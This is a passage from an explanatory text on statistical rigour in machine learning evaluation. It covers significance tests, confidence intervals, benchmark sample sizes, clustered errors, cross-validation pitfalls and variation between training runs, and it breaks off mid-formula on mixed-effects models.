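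The scale of the problem became clear in 2015, when the Open Science Collaboration published its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that 97% of the original studies had significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects in the replications were about half as large.

The 64% of original findings that did not replicate are not necessarily false, because a replication can miss a real effect or differ from the original in a way that matters. But the 97% rate of significant results in the original studies is suspicious on its own. Even if every hypothesis had been true, studies with 80% power would have found significant results only about 80% of the time, so some failures must be missing from the record. We would also expect replications to find smaller effects if journals had selected the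 originals for significance.

Psychologists responded with several reforms, most of them voluntary. More researchers now preregister their studies, and one public registry has over 100,000 entries. Some journals offer registered reports, in which referees judge the research question and methods before the data are collected. If the editors accept the plan, they publish the paper whatever the results, so researchers gain nothing by searching for significant ones. Groups of laboratories have also jointly repeated influential experiments, and some journals reject papers that do not meet their reproducibility standards.

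Vaccaro reports that preregistered studies tend to show smaller effects and more null results. This fits the idea that preregistration removes false positives, although psychologists who choose to preregister may already be more careful, or may test different kinds of ideas. Small incentives have sometimes worked too. At one journal that printed a badge on papers with good practices, the share of papers with public data rose from 3% to 39%. Public data helps other researchers find errors but doesn't prevent them.

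Psychologists have criticised significance tests since at least the 1960s and still use them. Peden and Sprenger say that papers now routinely give standard errors and effect sizes as well. They attribute the slow pace of reform to an unwillingness to change habits, especially among senior researchers and editors who could impose new rules.

### Why these fields adopted such rules

Scarce data partly explain why these fields rely more on statistical inference than machine learning does. A company that has spent 100 million dollars on a trial will not run it ten more times to see whether the result holds, and an economist has only one history of each country's inflation to study. These researchers need a way to judge how much they can conclude from the data they have. In machine learning, a sceptical reader can sometimes run the program again on new examples.

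Cheap experiments need their own rules, though, because researchers can try many versions and report the best, as Leamer argued about computers. Vaccaro points out that recruiting people is expensive, which limits how many versions of an experiment a psychologist can try. Traditional machine learning tests are cheap to rerun, but the fixed test set and scoring rule leave researchers fewer choices. Vaccaro worries most about experiments that treat language models as if they were human participants, since these are cheap and leave almost every choice to the researcher. In a demonstration with 2,430 versions of one such experiment, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

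The need for statistical tests also depends on the size of the effects. The drug in the heart-trial example saves two patients in every 100, which no doctor could notice from experience. Early gains in machine learning were often too big to need a test, like the lead of the best MNIST entry over the simple linear method. The gaps between neighbouring entries were far smaller, and gaps that small need a test, as they do in medicine.

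Patients who take a drug and governments that set a minimum wage rely on research they can rarely check themselves. They can suffer serious harm if it is wrong, so regulators and ethics committees act on their behalf. Readers of machine learning papers have traditionally been other researchers, who can test a method before relying on it. That protection is weaker when a company builds the method into a product.

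None of these reasons was enough without some public failure. Psychologists had been studying small effects with noisy measurements for decades before most of them changed their research practices, and Congress required drug makers to prove that their drugs worked only after thalidomide.

### The same errors in psychology and machine learning

*The worst of both worlds*, by Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, draws on hundreds of papers to match errors that critics have found in social psychology with similar errors in supervised learning. It does not count how often each error occurs, so it cannot show which field makes more of them. The table gives some of the pairs.

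| | Social psychology | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated goal | A p-value below 0.05 | A score above the best published one |
| Data | Small samples, noisy measurements | Wrong labels, too few examples of some cases |
| Choices made after seeing results | Which outliers to drop, which outcome to report | Which data to filter out, which score to report |
| Weak comparison | A hypothesis of no effect that nobody believed | A simple or badly tuned baseline |
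| Misplaced trust | Random assignment and significance tests | The split between training and test data |
| Overbroad claim | A finding about "people" from a narrow sample | "Reading comprehension" from one dataset |

Researchers in psychology and machine learning both aim for a number that stands in for what they want to know. A psychologist can reach statistical significance with an effect too small to matter, and a machine learning researcher can set a record with a method that fails outside the benchmark.

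Hullman and colleagues also argue that many claims in psychology and machine learning are almost impossible to refute. When a psychologist predicts only that one group will score higher, critics have to show that there is no difference at all, which is difficult. A machine learning paper typically claims that a method reaches some score on a particular dataset. New data cannot contradict this, because the dataset's creators rarely described its source well enough for anyone to draw another sample from it. The few times researchers have tried to collect a matching sample, the original claims have not held up.

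Psychologists read a fitted equation as a description of what causes behaviour, so an equation that leaves out an important cause can mislead them even if it fits well. Machine learning researchers have traditionally needed only good predictions. But a model can predict well for the wrong reason, for instance by relying on the texture of an object in a photograph instead of its shape, and then fail on new pictures. Hullman and colleagues think machine learning may recover more easily from such failures because the field rewards people who redefine a problem to get around a weakness. For example, the discovery that tiny changes to a picture could fool image classifiers led researchers to develop training methods that made classifiers harder to fool.

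The "worst of both worlds" in the title refers to researchers borrowing methods from the other field without learning their limits. Psychologists might trust a finding just because they used a test set, and machine learning researchers might trust one just because they ran a significance test. Hullman and colleagues note that preregistration will not make a psychology experiment replicate if the noise is much larger than the effect. Similarly, a significance test cannot make up for a badly tuned baseline.

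## Significance tests and confidence intervals for comparing models

The right test depends on what a researcher wants to claim. Williams, following a 1998 paper by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, distinguishes claims about two trained models, two training methods on one task, and two training methods across many tasks. A test supports a claim only if it accounts for the variation that could make the claim wrong, which may come from the test questions, the training data or the choice of tasks.

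| Procedure | What it takes in | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | Two models' right and wrong answers to the same questions | This model is better on questions like these |
| Paired t-test or paired bootstrap | Two models' scores or outputs on the same questions | This model is better on questions like these |
| Corrected t-test, 5×2 test | Two methods' scores on repeated splits of one dataset | This method learns better from data like these |
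| Wilcoxon signed-ranks test | One score per dataset for each of two methods | This method is better on datasets like these |
| Friedman test | One score per dataset for each of several methods | The methods differ on datasets like these |

### Two models on the same questions

The two models in the earlier example scored 81% and 80% on 1,000 questions. If the scores were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. But both models answered the same questions, and a question that both get right or both get wrong doesn't show which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the questions that exactly one model gets right. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either one.

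The result depends heavily on how often the models disagree:

| | Frequent disagreement | Rare disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 775 | 798 |
| Only the new model right | 35 | 12 |
| Only the baseline right | 25 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 165 | 188 |
| Exact p-value | 0.25 | 0.013 |
| 95% interval for the lead | −0.5 to +2.5 points | +0.3 to +1.7 points |

The new model leads by ten questions in both columns. Sixty coin tosses split 35 to 25 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time. Fourteen tosses split 12 to 2 or more unevenly in only 212 of 16,384 possible sequences, which gives the p-value of 0.013. We might expect the second pattern if the new model is a small modification of the baseline and shares most of its mistakes.

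The intervals come from the paired standard error. If *q* is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right and *d* is the lead, then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q-d^2}{n}}$$

This is about 0.8 points in the first column and 0.4 in the second. The figure of 1.8 points assumes that the two models' mistakes are unrelated, in which case they would disagree on about 314 questions. A reader can't calculate *q* from a results table that gives only 81% and 80%. *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues, 2022) recommends publishing each model's predictions with the paper, which would let anyone run the paired test.

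When answers are scored on a scale rather than marked right or wrong, researchers can compare two models with a paired t-test on the per-question score differences.

Some scores, such as the translation score BLEU, are calculated from the whole output at once rather than averaged over questions. The bootstrap helps with these because it works with any scoring rule. The researcher draws 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test, with replacement, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. In the paired version, both models' answers to a question stay together. The researcher recomputes the two scores and their difference, then repeats this many times. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes an evaluation tool, uses 1,000 repetitions as an example. The middle 95% of the differences gives the 95% confidence interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary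 for ordinary averages on large tests, where the standard-error formula is enough.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions a paired comparison needs. For 80% power at the 0.05 threshold it reduces to

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,v}{\delta^2}$$

where *δ* is the true lead and *v* is the variance of the per-question difference between the models. The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values that correspond to the threshold and the power. For right-or-wrong answers, *v* is roughly the share of questions on which the models disagree.

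Because *δ* is squared, detecting half the lead takes four times as many questions. In Miller's example, *v* is 1/9 and the lead is three points, which requires 969 questions. A one-point lead would require about 8,700, and a half-point lead about 35,000. Pairing reduces the number of questions needed, but halving the lead still quadruples it. When the models disagree on 6% of questions, as in the 35-to-25 case, detecting a one-point lead takes about 4,700 questions with pairing and roughly 25,000 without.

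Many benchmarks are far smaller than this. Bowyer and colleagues point out that specialised benchmarks with expert-written questions tend to be short because they are expensive to build. The table applies Miller's formula, with *v* = 1/9, to several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | Smallest lead that a test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 15 | about 24 points |
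| MLE-bench (data science competitions) | 75 | about 11 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | about 7 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | about 300 | about 5 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 500 | about 4 points |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 5,000 | about 1.3 points |

The true figures depend on how similar the models are, and the formula is unreliable with only 15 questions. Still, a two-point lead on most of these benchmarks is weak evidence that one model is better. According to *evalci* (2026), a description of a statistics package, a 2020 study by Card and colleagues found that test sets of standard size in language processing had too little statistical power to reliably detect many of the improvements that papers reported as significant.

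Low power also inflates the leads that do reach significance, as it did in psychology. With *v* at 1/9 and 164 questions, an observed lead must exceed about five points to be significant, so if a model is truly two points better, any significant lead it shows is an overestimate.

### Related questions and repeated answers

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks for language models break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, or by translating the same question into several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong.

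The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists developed. It adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group, which grows when their scores tend to rise and fall together. Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, so the test is only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. Clustering nearly doubled the error on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, but added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

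Clustered standard errors are reliable only with a reasonable number of groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this with a small mathematics model and GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of the same school problem from a template. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual 95% interval hardly changed in width, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates with the bootstrap raised this only to 85%. In a similar experiment with 40 SWE-bench tasks from a single software project, the resampled intervals never contained the true score, because resampling a single group always returns the same data.

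Qiu therefore took the missing information from earlier data. The correction multiplies the interval's width by the square root of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per group and *ρ* is the correlation between questions in the same group. For GSM-Symbolic, *ρ* was about 0.74, so with ten variants per template the interval became 2.8 times as wide. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. The correction worked less well for a score that counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, with coverage as low as 76%. The size of the problem also varies a lot between benchmarks. For a typical system on SWE-bench, differences between software projects accounted for only about 3% of the variance in results.

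Language models add another kind of noise because they usually generate answers partly at random, so the same model may get a question right once and wrong the next time. Asking each question *K* times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of test questions. Miller works out the case in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. In that case, two answers per question cut the total variance of a score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. When comparing two such models on 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable lead from 13.2 points to about 7.5.

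Researchers must average the repeated answers to each question before computing the standard error. Treating 198 questions with ten answers each as 1,980 independent observations would make the error bars too small.

Researchers can also remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are, but Miller advises against it. In the same evenly spread case, on true-or-false questions, a model at zero temperature always answers a question correctly if its chance of doing so was previously above one half, and otherwise always gets it wrong. The variance of a score based on one answer per question stays the same, but repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

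Reported error bars often don't account for these complications. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

### Error bars on small benchmarks

Researchers disagree about how to compute an interval when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. The usual formula, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. The formula can be badly wrong when there are few observations. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, it gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%.

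The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this problem. It includes every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising, instead of estimating the noise from the observed score. For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated many small tests with known true accuracies and checked how often each type of interval contained the true value (its coverage). With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval had 92.5% coverage, and coverage was lower on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, as were the usual intervals for paired comparisons and clustered questions. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that with fewer than 50 examples and high accuracy, coverage was often below 90% and sometimes near 60%. Wilson intervals performed well in both sets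 of simulations.

For more complicated cases, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumption about which accuracies are plausible and update it with the data. They argue that their methods do no worse than the usual ones on large benchmarks. Arawjo disagrees in one case, reporting that a paired Bayesian method for right-or-wrong scores gets worse beyond about 125 questions. Arawjo also warns against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 questions.

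The dispute over which interval formula to use matters little for a test of 1,000 questions. If a model answers 810 correctly, the ends of the Wilson interval and the usual one differ by about a tenth of a percentage point. At that size, ignoring clustering or pairing in the data is a much bigger mistake than picking the wrong formula.

### Cross-validation and the biomedical study

Researchers need results from several training sets to support a claim about a training method. When data are scarce, they usually get these by cross-validation. They divide the dataset into, say, ten parts called folds, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set. Running two methods on the same folds gives ten pairs of scores, and a paired t-test on the ten differences seems natural.

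The trouble is that any two of the ten training sets share eight folds, so the differences are not independent. Suppose there are *J* differences with sample variance *s²*, and any two of them have correlation *ρ*. The standard error of their average is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{s^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)}$$

The ordinary t-test leaves out the second term. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds can make the first term arbitrarily small but does not change the second, so the test's p-value tends to keep falling without any new data.

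Nobody can estimate *ρ* from ordinary cross-validation results alone. The corrected t-test, which Nadeau and Bengio published in 2003, assumes that *ρ* equals the share of the data in each test fold. With ten folds, *ρ* is 1/10 and the second term is 1/9. This increases the standard error by a factor of about 1.5 for one round of cross-validation and almost 6 for 30 rounds. Dietterich's 5×2 test instead uses five rounds of two-fold cross-validation.

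Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (2026), measured how often researchers compare predictions with a test that wrongly assumes cross-validation folds are independent. They searched journals with an impact factor of at least 15 for studies from June 2020 to June 2025 that used cross-validation to compare predictions. Of the 1,875 studies they found, 1,008 did not clearly report a test or an interval for the comparison. The team excluded another 602 because the procedure was unclear or did not use results from the folds, 54 because they reported only confidence intervals, and one because it had a different error. Of the remaining 210 studies, 204 (97%) made this mistake.

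The share did not differ detectably by year, field, impact factor or journal policy. Studies with public data and code were no better. The team attributes the mistake to a gap in training, and some members admit to having made it themselves.

The 97% applies only to studies that tested results from the folds and described the test clearly, not to all biomedical machine learning papers. The 204 studies are about 11% of the 1,875 that compared models, although there are probably more such studies among those with unclear descriptions.

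Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake by simulating comparisons with no real difference. They took a sample from a dataset, made two copies, and scrambled the same share of the labels at random in each. They trained the same algorithm on both copies, so any significant difference was a false positive, which a valid test should produce at most 5% of the time. Across 420 scenarios built from four datasets, the paired t-test and the similar Wilcoxon test produced false positives about 19% of the time after one round of ten-fold cross-validation. After 30 rounds, the rate was 77%.

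The 5×2 test kept the false positive rate at or below 5%, but the corrected t-test's rate was significantly above 5% in 44% of scenarios with ten folds and 19% with five. Zeng and colleagues propose a new test, SHARP, which randomly splits the data into halves and cross-validates within each. The halves share no data, so their results are independent and can be used to estimate *ρ*. SHARP controlled false positives, and its power to detect real differences was about 28 percentage points higher than that of the 5×2 test. But it trains on only half of the data, which may put methods that need a lot of data at a disadvantage. In a second type of simulation, the corrected t-test also controlled false positives and had about the same power as SHARP. The corrected test needs no change to the experiment, so it seems a reasonable choice for most researchers.

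Zeng and colleagues stress that an invalid test does not make a finding false. Cross-validation still gives a fair estimate of the size of the difference, and a large difference may well remain significant under a valid test.

### Comparisons across datasets

For a claim about many tasks, the sample consists of datasets, not the individual questions in them. Demšar gives an example using C4.5, a program that learns decision trees (chains of simple questions that end in a prediction). He ran it on 14 datasets, once with one setting fixed at zero and once with that setting tuned. The score was the AUC, the chance that a program ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Tuning raised the score on ten datasets, lowered it on two and left two unchanged.

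The Wilcoxon signed-ranks test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs. The largest change, a gain of 0.063 on lymphography data, has rank 14. The ranks of the ten gains add up to 91.5 and those of the two losses to 10.5. The two unchanged datasets have ranks 1 and 2, and splitting their total of 3 evenly between the sides gives 93 against 12. If tuning made no difference, each side would have about 52.5 on average. With 14 datasets, a smaller sum of 21 or less is significant at the 0.05 level, so the tuned version is significantly better.

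Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to a t-test for three reasons. A gain of two points may mean something different on an easy dataset than on a hard one, so averaging the gains makes little sense. One dataset with an extreme result can dominate the average. And a t-test on fewer than about 30 datasets requires the differences to follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with so few. Using ranks avoids most of these problems, although larger differences still count for more.

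When there are more than two methods, the Friedman test ranks them on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. If they do, a follow-up such as the Nemenyi test identifies which pairs differ. Ranks ignore the size of the differences, as an example from Williams shows. A language model and a smaller specialised network were tested on picking out natural sentences that mix two languages, for 11 language pairs. The language model was more accurate on seven. The Friedman test gives a p-value of 0.37, and it would give the same value whether the language model won each of those seven by one sentence or by hundreds.

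### Many comparisons at once

A leaderboard of 20 models has 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally good, we would expect nine or ten pairs to differ significantly at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.00026, which keeps the chance of one or more false positives to at most 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee with more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/190, the next with 0.05/189, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the differences it flags.

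In the language-mixing example, Williams ran McNemar's test separately on each of the 11 pairs. The p-value was 0.045 for Danish–English, 0.00067 for Turkish–English, and above 0.05 for the rest. The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.0045, so only the Turkish–English result remains significant.

The corrections work only if researchers count every comparison they made. The software that *evalci* describes therefore corrects across all pairs of models, including those the user might prefer not to report. Arawjo warns, however, that the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the comparisons use the same questions, because their results tend to be positively correlated.

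### The case against significance testing

Drummond argues that significance tests are a poor way to decide which machine learning research deserves attention. The usual test starts from the hypothesis that two algorithms perform exactly the same, but there is almost always some difference, however small, and with enough data a test will find it. Conferences then accept papers with small but statistically significant improvements and reject novel ideas for insufficient evaluation. A significant result can also come from a poorly tuned baseline.

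His objection to benchmarks applies to more than significance tests. A p-value assumes that the data are a random sample from some population, but the standard datasets were not sampled that way. In one dataset on DNA splicing, half the examples are positive, compared with about one in twenty in real DNA. As a group, the datasets also do not represent the problems that people meet in practice. Miller avoids this difficulty by assuming that the questions came from an imaginary pool, but a researcher who uses the interval to predict performance elsewhere has to argue that the pool resembles the intended use.

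Jessica Hullman worries about what would happen if testing became the norm. In a 2022 blog post, she describes computer scientists who see significance tests as the obvious fix for comparisons of bare scores. In the replies, she accepts that a test could be an improvement on scores with no measure of uncertainty. But in other fields, she says, researchers came to treat getting a p-value below the threshold as the goal and stopped discussing how big a difference was, what caused the variation or whether it mattered in use. One commenter replies that people can apply any standard mindlessly. He has seen many papers claim superiority based on single scores and wants to know whether chance could explain the difference.

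The claim that some difference always exists is strongest for very large test sets. On a benchmark of a few hundred questions, the more common problem is that a significance test misses real differences. Drummond and Hullman's concern about incentives is harder to answer, because psychologists and economists have distorted their results to reach significance.

Drummond would replace tests with confidence intervals, at least in the short term, so that readers can judge whether one model's lead over another is large enough to matter. But as Bowyer and colleagues point out, a 95% interval that excludes zero corresponds exactly to a significant result at the 0.05 level and relies on the same assumptions. A confidence interval is therefore as wrong as a p-value when both are computed from ten folds with overlapping training sets, and as misleading when both come from an unrepresentative benchmark.

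### Bayesian comparison

Williams recommends a larger change, to Bayesian comparison, which gives a probability for each possible size of the lead, based on the data and a starting assumption (the prior). The researcher also decides in advance which leads are too small to matter, a range Williams calls the region of practical equivalence. The comparison then gives the probability that the first model is better by a meaningful amount, that the second is, and that the two are practically equal. If one of these probabilities reaches a threshold such as 95%, the researcher accepts that conclusion. Otherwise the data are insufficient to decide. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that two models are practically equal.

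For the 35-to-25 example, with a prior that favours neither model and Williams's default region, the method gives about a 70% probability that the new model is meaningfully better, 28% that the two are practically equal and 2% that the baseline is better. A researcher who had to choose would pick the new model, but 70% is far below the 95% threshold. These probabilities are more informative than a p-value of 0.25, which many readers would take as a sign of no difference.

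The Danish–English result shows that the two approaches can lead to different conclusions. Its p-value of 0.045 is just significant, but the Bayesian analysis gives a 57% probability that the smaller network is meaningfully better and a 43% probability that the two networks are practically equal.

The outcome depends on how large a difference the researcher treats as negligible. For right-or-wrong answers, Williams's default calls two models equal if each wins between about 45% and 55% of the questions on which they disagree. By this rule, the 12-to-2 split is a clear win for the new model. A researcher who regards any lead under one percentage point as negligible would be undecided, because the observed lead is exactly one point. Williams acknowledges that the choice depends on the application, since one point matters more when a program's error rate is 5% than when it is 25%.

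Critics can also dispute the choice of prior. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that treats every accuracy as equally likely. When they simulated models that were mostly very good or mostly very bad, their intervals generally contained the true value at least as often as the usual intervals did.

Better statistics also cannot correct an unfair comparison. In another of Williams's examples, four programs judged whether a mouse was visible in each second of video. The 20,343 test examples came from only 176 combinations of mouse and video clip, so Williams averaged the scores within each combination before testing. Logistic regression, a simple method, beat a support vector machine with a p-value of about 4 in 100 billion, and the Bayesian probability that it was meaningfully better was essentially 100%. But the score rewarded well-calibrated probabilities, which support vector machines are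 known not to produce. After Williams applied a standard adjustment to the outputs of all four programs, the data no longer showed whether the two methods were different or the same in practical terms.

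## Variation between training runs

Training the same program twice on the same data usually gives two different scores, and a significance test on one model's answers does not account for this variation. What researchers learn from repeated training depends on what they change between runs.

### Where the variation comes from

Besides randomizing the starting weights and the order of the examples, many training recipes switch off random parts of the network at each step (dropout) or alter the examples at random, for instance by cropping a photograph. Researchers also usually split the data at random and often try random combinations of hyperparameters to find good ones.

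Hardware adds some unintended randomness. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. On a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains most networks, thousands of parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order, and the resulting tiny differences grow during training. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, cite a 2020 experiment in which 16 identical training runs gave accuracies from 9% to 99%. That range is extreme, and the lowest score presumably came from a run that failed to learn.

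A paper that reports "five seeds" has usually changed only some of these things:

| Source | Does a new seed change it? |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Yes, but when researchers adapt an existing model, only the weights they add |
| Order of the examples | Usually |
| Dropout and random changes to examples | Usually |
| Split into training and test data | Only if the researchers draw a new split for each run |
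| Hyperparameter search | Only if the researchers repeat the search |
| Hardware and software | Not controlled by the seed, and can change the result even when the seed stays the same |

Bouthillier and colleagues measured these sources one at a time on five tasks: classifying small photographs, outlining objects in photographs, judging the sentiment of a sentence, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system. For each source, they trained 200 models, changing only that source's seed each time. They also ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches with each of three search methods. Redrawing the data caused much more variation than changing the starting weights, which mattered about as much as the order of the examples. On the object-outlining task, they could not get identical results even with every seed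 fixed.

### The average of several runs

If a method's score varies between runs with variance *σ²*, and the runs are independent, the average of *k* runs has variance

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Runs that share a test set are not independent, because an easy test set raises all their scores together. If any two runs have correlation *ρ*, the variance of their sum contains *k* terms of size *σ²*, one for each run, and *k*(*k* − 1) terms of size *ρσ²*, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *k²* gives

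$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as researchers add runs, but the second grows towards *ρσ²* and stays there.

Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 1 point across splits and 0.5 points across seeds on the same split. The total variance is 1.25, of which the split contributes 1, so two runs on the same split have a correlation of 0.8. The table shows the standard deviation of the average.

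| Number of runs | New seeds, same split | New seed and new split each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

A researcher with five runs on one split would see scores that differ by about half a point and calculate a standard error of 0.22. As a statement about how the method does on data of this kind, that is almost five times too small. (The right-hand column is a little optimistic, because new splits of one dataset overlap, as they do in cross-validation.)

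Sharing one split matters less when researchers compare two methods on it, because an easy test set raises both scores. But a split can suit one method better than the other, and running more seeds will not reveal this.

Bouthillier and colleagues compared partial repeats of a training run with complete repeats, each with a new split, new seeds and a new hyperparameter search. When they changed only the starting weights, even 100 runs were at best about as precise as two complete repeats. When they changed everything except the hyperparameters, 100 runs were as precise as between two and 100 complete repeats, depending on the task. These 100 runs took 21 hours of computing, against 1,070 hours for 100 complete repeats. Researchers who can do several runs therefore gain precision with no extra computing if they also redraw the split.

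They also simulated how often different rules lead to the right conclusion. Under the simplest rule, a researcher trains each method once and calls the new one better if it wins by a typical published margin. This rule declared a winner about 10% of the time when the methods were equally good, and it missed about 75% of real improvements. Averaging 50 runs with the same margin reduced false positives to under 5% but missed about 90% of real improvements, because the margin did not shrink as the averages became more precise.

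They recommend pairing the runs and counting how often the new method wins. The new method is judged better if the whole confidence interval for that share is above 50% and its upper end is at least 75%. This rule produced about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of real improvements. They chose the 75% cut-off because it worked on their five tasks, so other fields might need a different one.

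### The best of several runs

Many researchers train several models and report only the best. The best of *n* runs is at or below some score *x* only if all *n* runs are. If a single run has probability *F*(*x*) of scoring *x* or less, and the runs are independent, the best has probability *F*(*x*)ⁿ. The derivative of this is the probability density of the best score, *n f*(*x*) *F*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹, where *f* is the density for a single run. The expected best score is therefore

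$$E_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n f(x)\, F(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

For scores that follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, this works out as *μ* + *c·σ*, where *c* depends only on *n*:

| Number of runs | *c* | Expected gain over a single run if *σ* is 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.3 |

If a group trains its new method ten times and compares the best run with a single run of the baseline, it will show an average gain of about 0.8 points even if the method is no better. Another group can beat that result just by training 100 times.

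The bias is smaller when researchers pick the run with the best score on validation data (a separate set for choosing between models) and then report its test score. Bajgar and colleagues show that the gain is then *r·c·σ*, where *r* is the correlation between validation and test scores and *σ* is the spread of the test scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the gain from ten runs falls to about 0.4 points. In some of their experiments the correlation was close to zero, so picking the run with the best validation score was almost the same as picking one at random.

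They propose that everyone report the expected best score from the same number of runs. They would keep best scores because a company that needs one translation program may well train several and use the best. To estimate the expected best of five from ten runs, a researcher ranks the ten by validation score and takes a weighted average of their test scores. The top run gets a weight of 41%, the second 26%, and the rest progressively less. Training more models then makes the estimate more precise without raising it.

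### Few-run comparisons in reinforcement learning

The danger of comparing methods on a few runs first drew wide attention in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error. The network's actions generate its own training data, so a bad start can affect all the data it collects afterwards.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated cheetah run, changing only the random seed. They divided the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016. The example shows that changing the seed can produce a difference this large, but it is weak evidence about how often that happens. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some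 of those pairs will look very different by chance.

In a more systematic check, *GEP-PG* (2018) trained another algorithm 40 times and made 1,000 comparisons between two random sets of 20 runs. On one simulated task, between 0% and 5.1% of the comparisons were significant, depending on the test and the scoring rule. Significance tests therefore seem to work as intended with 20 runs per side. But *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), which explains how to choose the number of runs by calculating statistical power, reports that none of the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used more than five.

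Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how variation between runs affects published rankings. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that allows only two to three hours of play per game. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs and reported the median score across the games. Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly drew small sets from their 100 runs to measure how much those medians varied by chance. They estimated that a reliable median needs 50 to 100 runs. They needed about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement.

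At least one published ranking was probably in the wrong order. In another case, researchers reported the highest score their winning algorithm reached during evaluation, while others reported the final score. When Agarwal and colleagues used the highest score for an older algorithm too, it did far better than the supposed winner.

Few groups can afford 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend better ways to summarize a handful. They replace the median with the average of the middle half of all scores, which varies less, and report it with a bootstrap confidence interval. They advise against significance tests, for much the same reasons as Drummond. Even these intervals are too narrow when there are only three runs.

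Small numbers of runs are still a problem. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety constraints, reports results from 20 runs on each of eight tasks. With only three of those runs, the uncertainty intervals overlapped for most of training, so it was unclear which method was best. The intervals narrowed quickly up to about five runs and slowly after that. The number of runs needed also depended on the task, and results on some tasks were still uncertain after ten runs.

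### Mixed-effects models

Researchers who average each run's score over the whole test lose the information about which items each run found difficult. A linear mixed-effects model keeps it by analysing every score of every run on every test item together. Psychologists use such models when several people rate the same sentences. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, apply them to comparisons of language programs. Their basic model for the score *Y* of one output is

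$$Y = \beta + \beta_c I_c + b_s + \varepsilon$$

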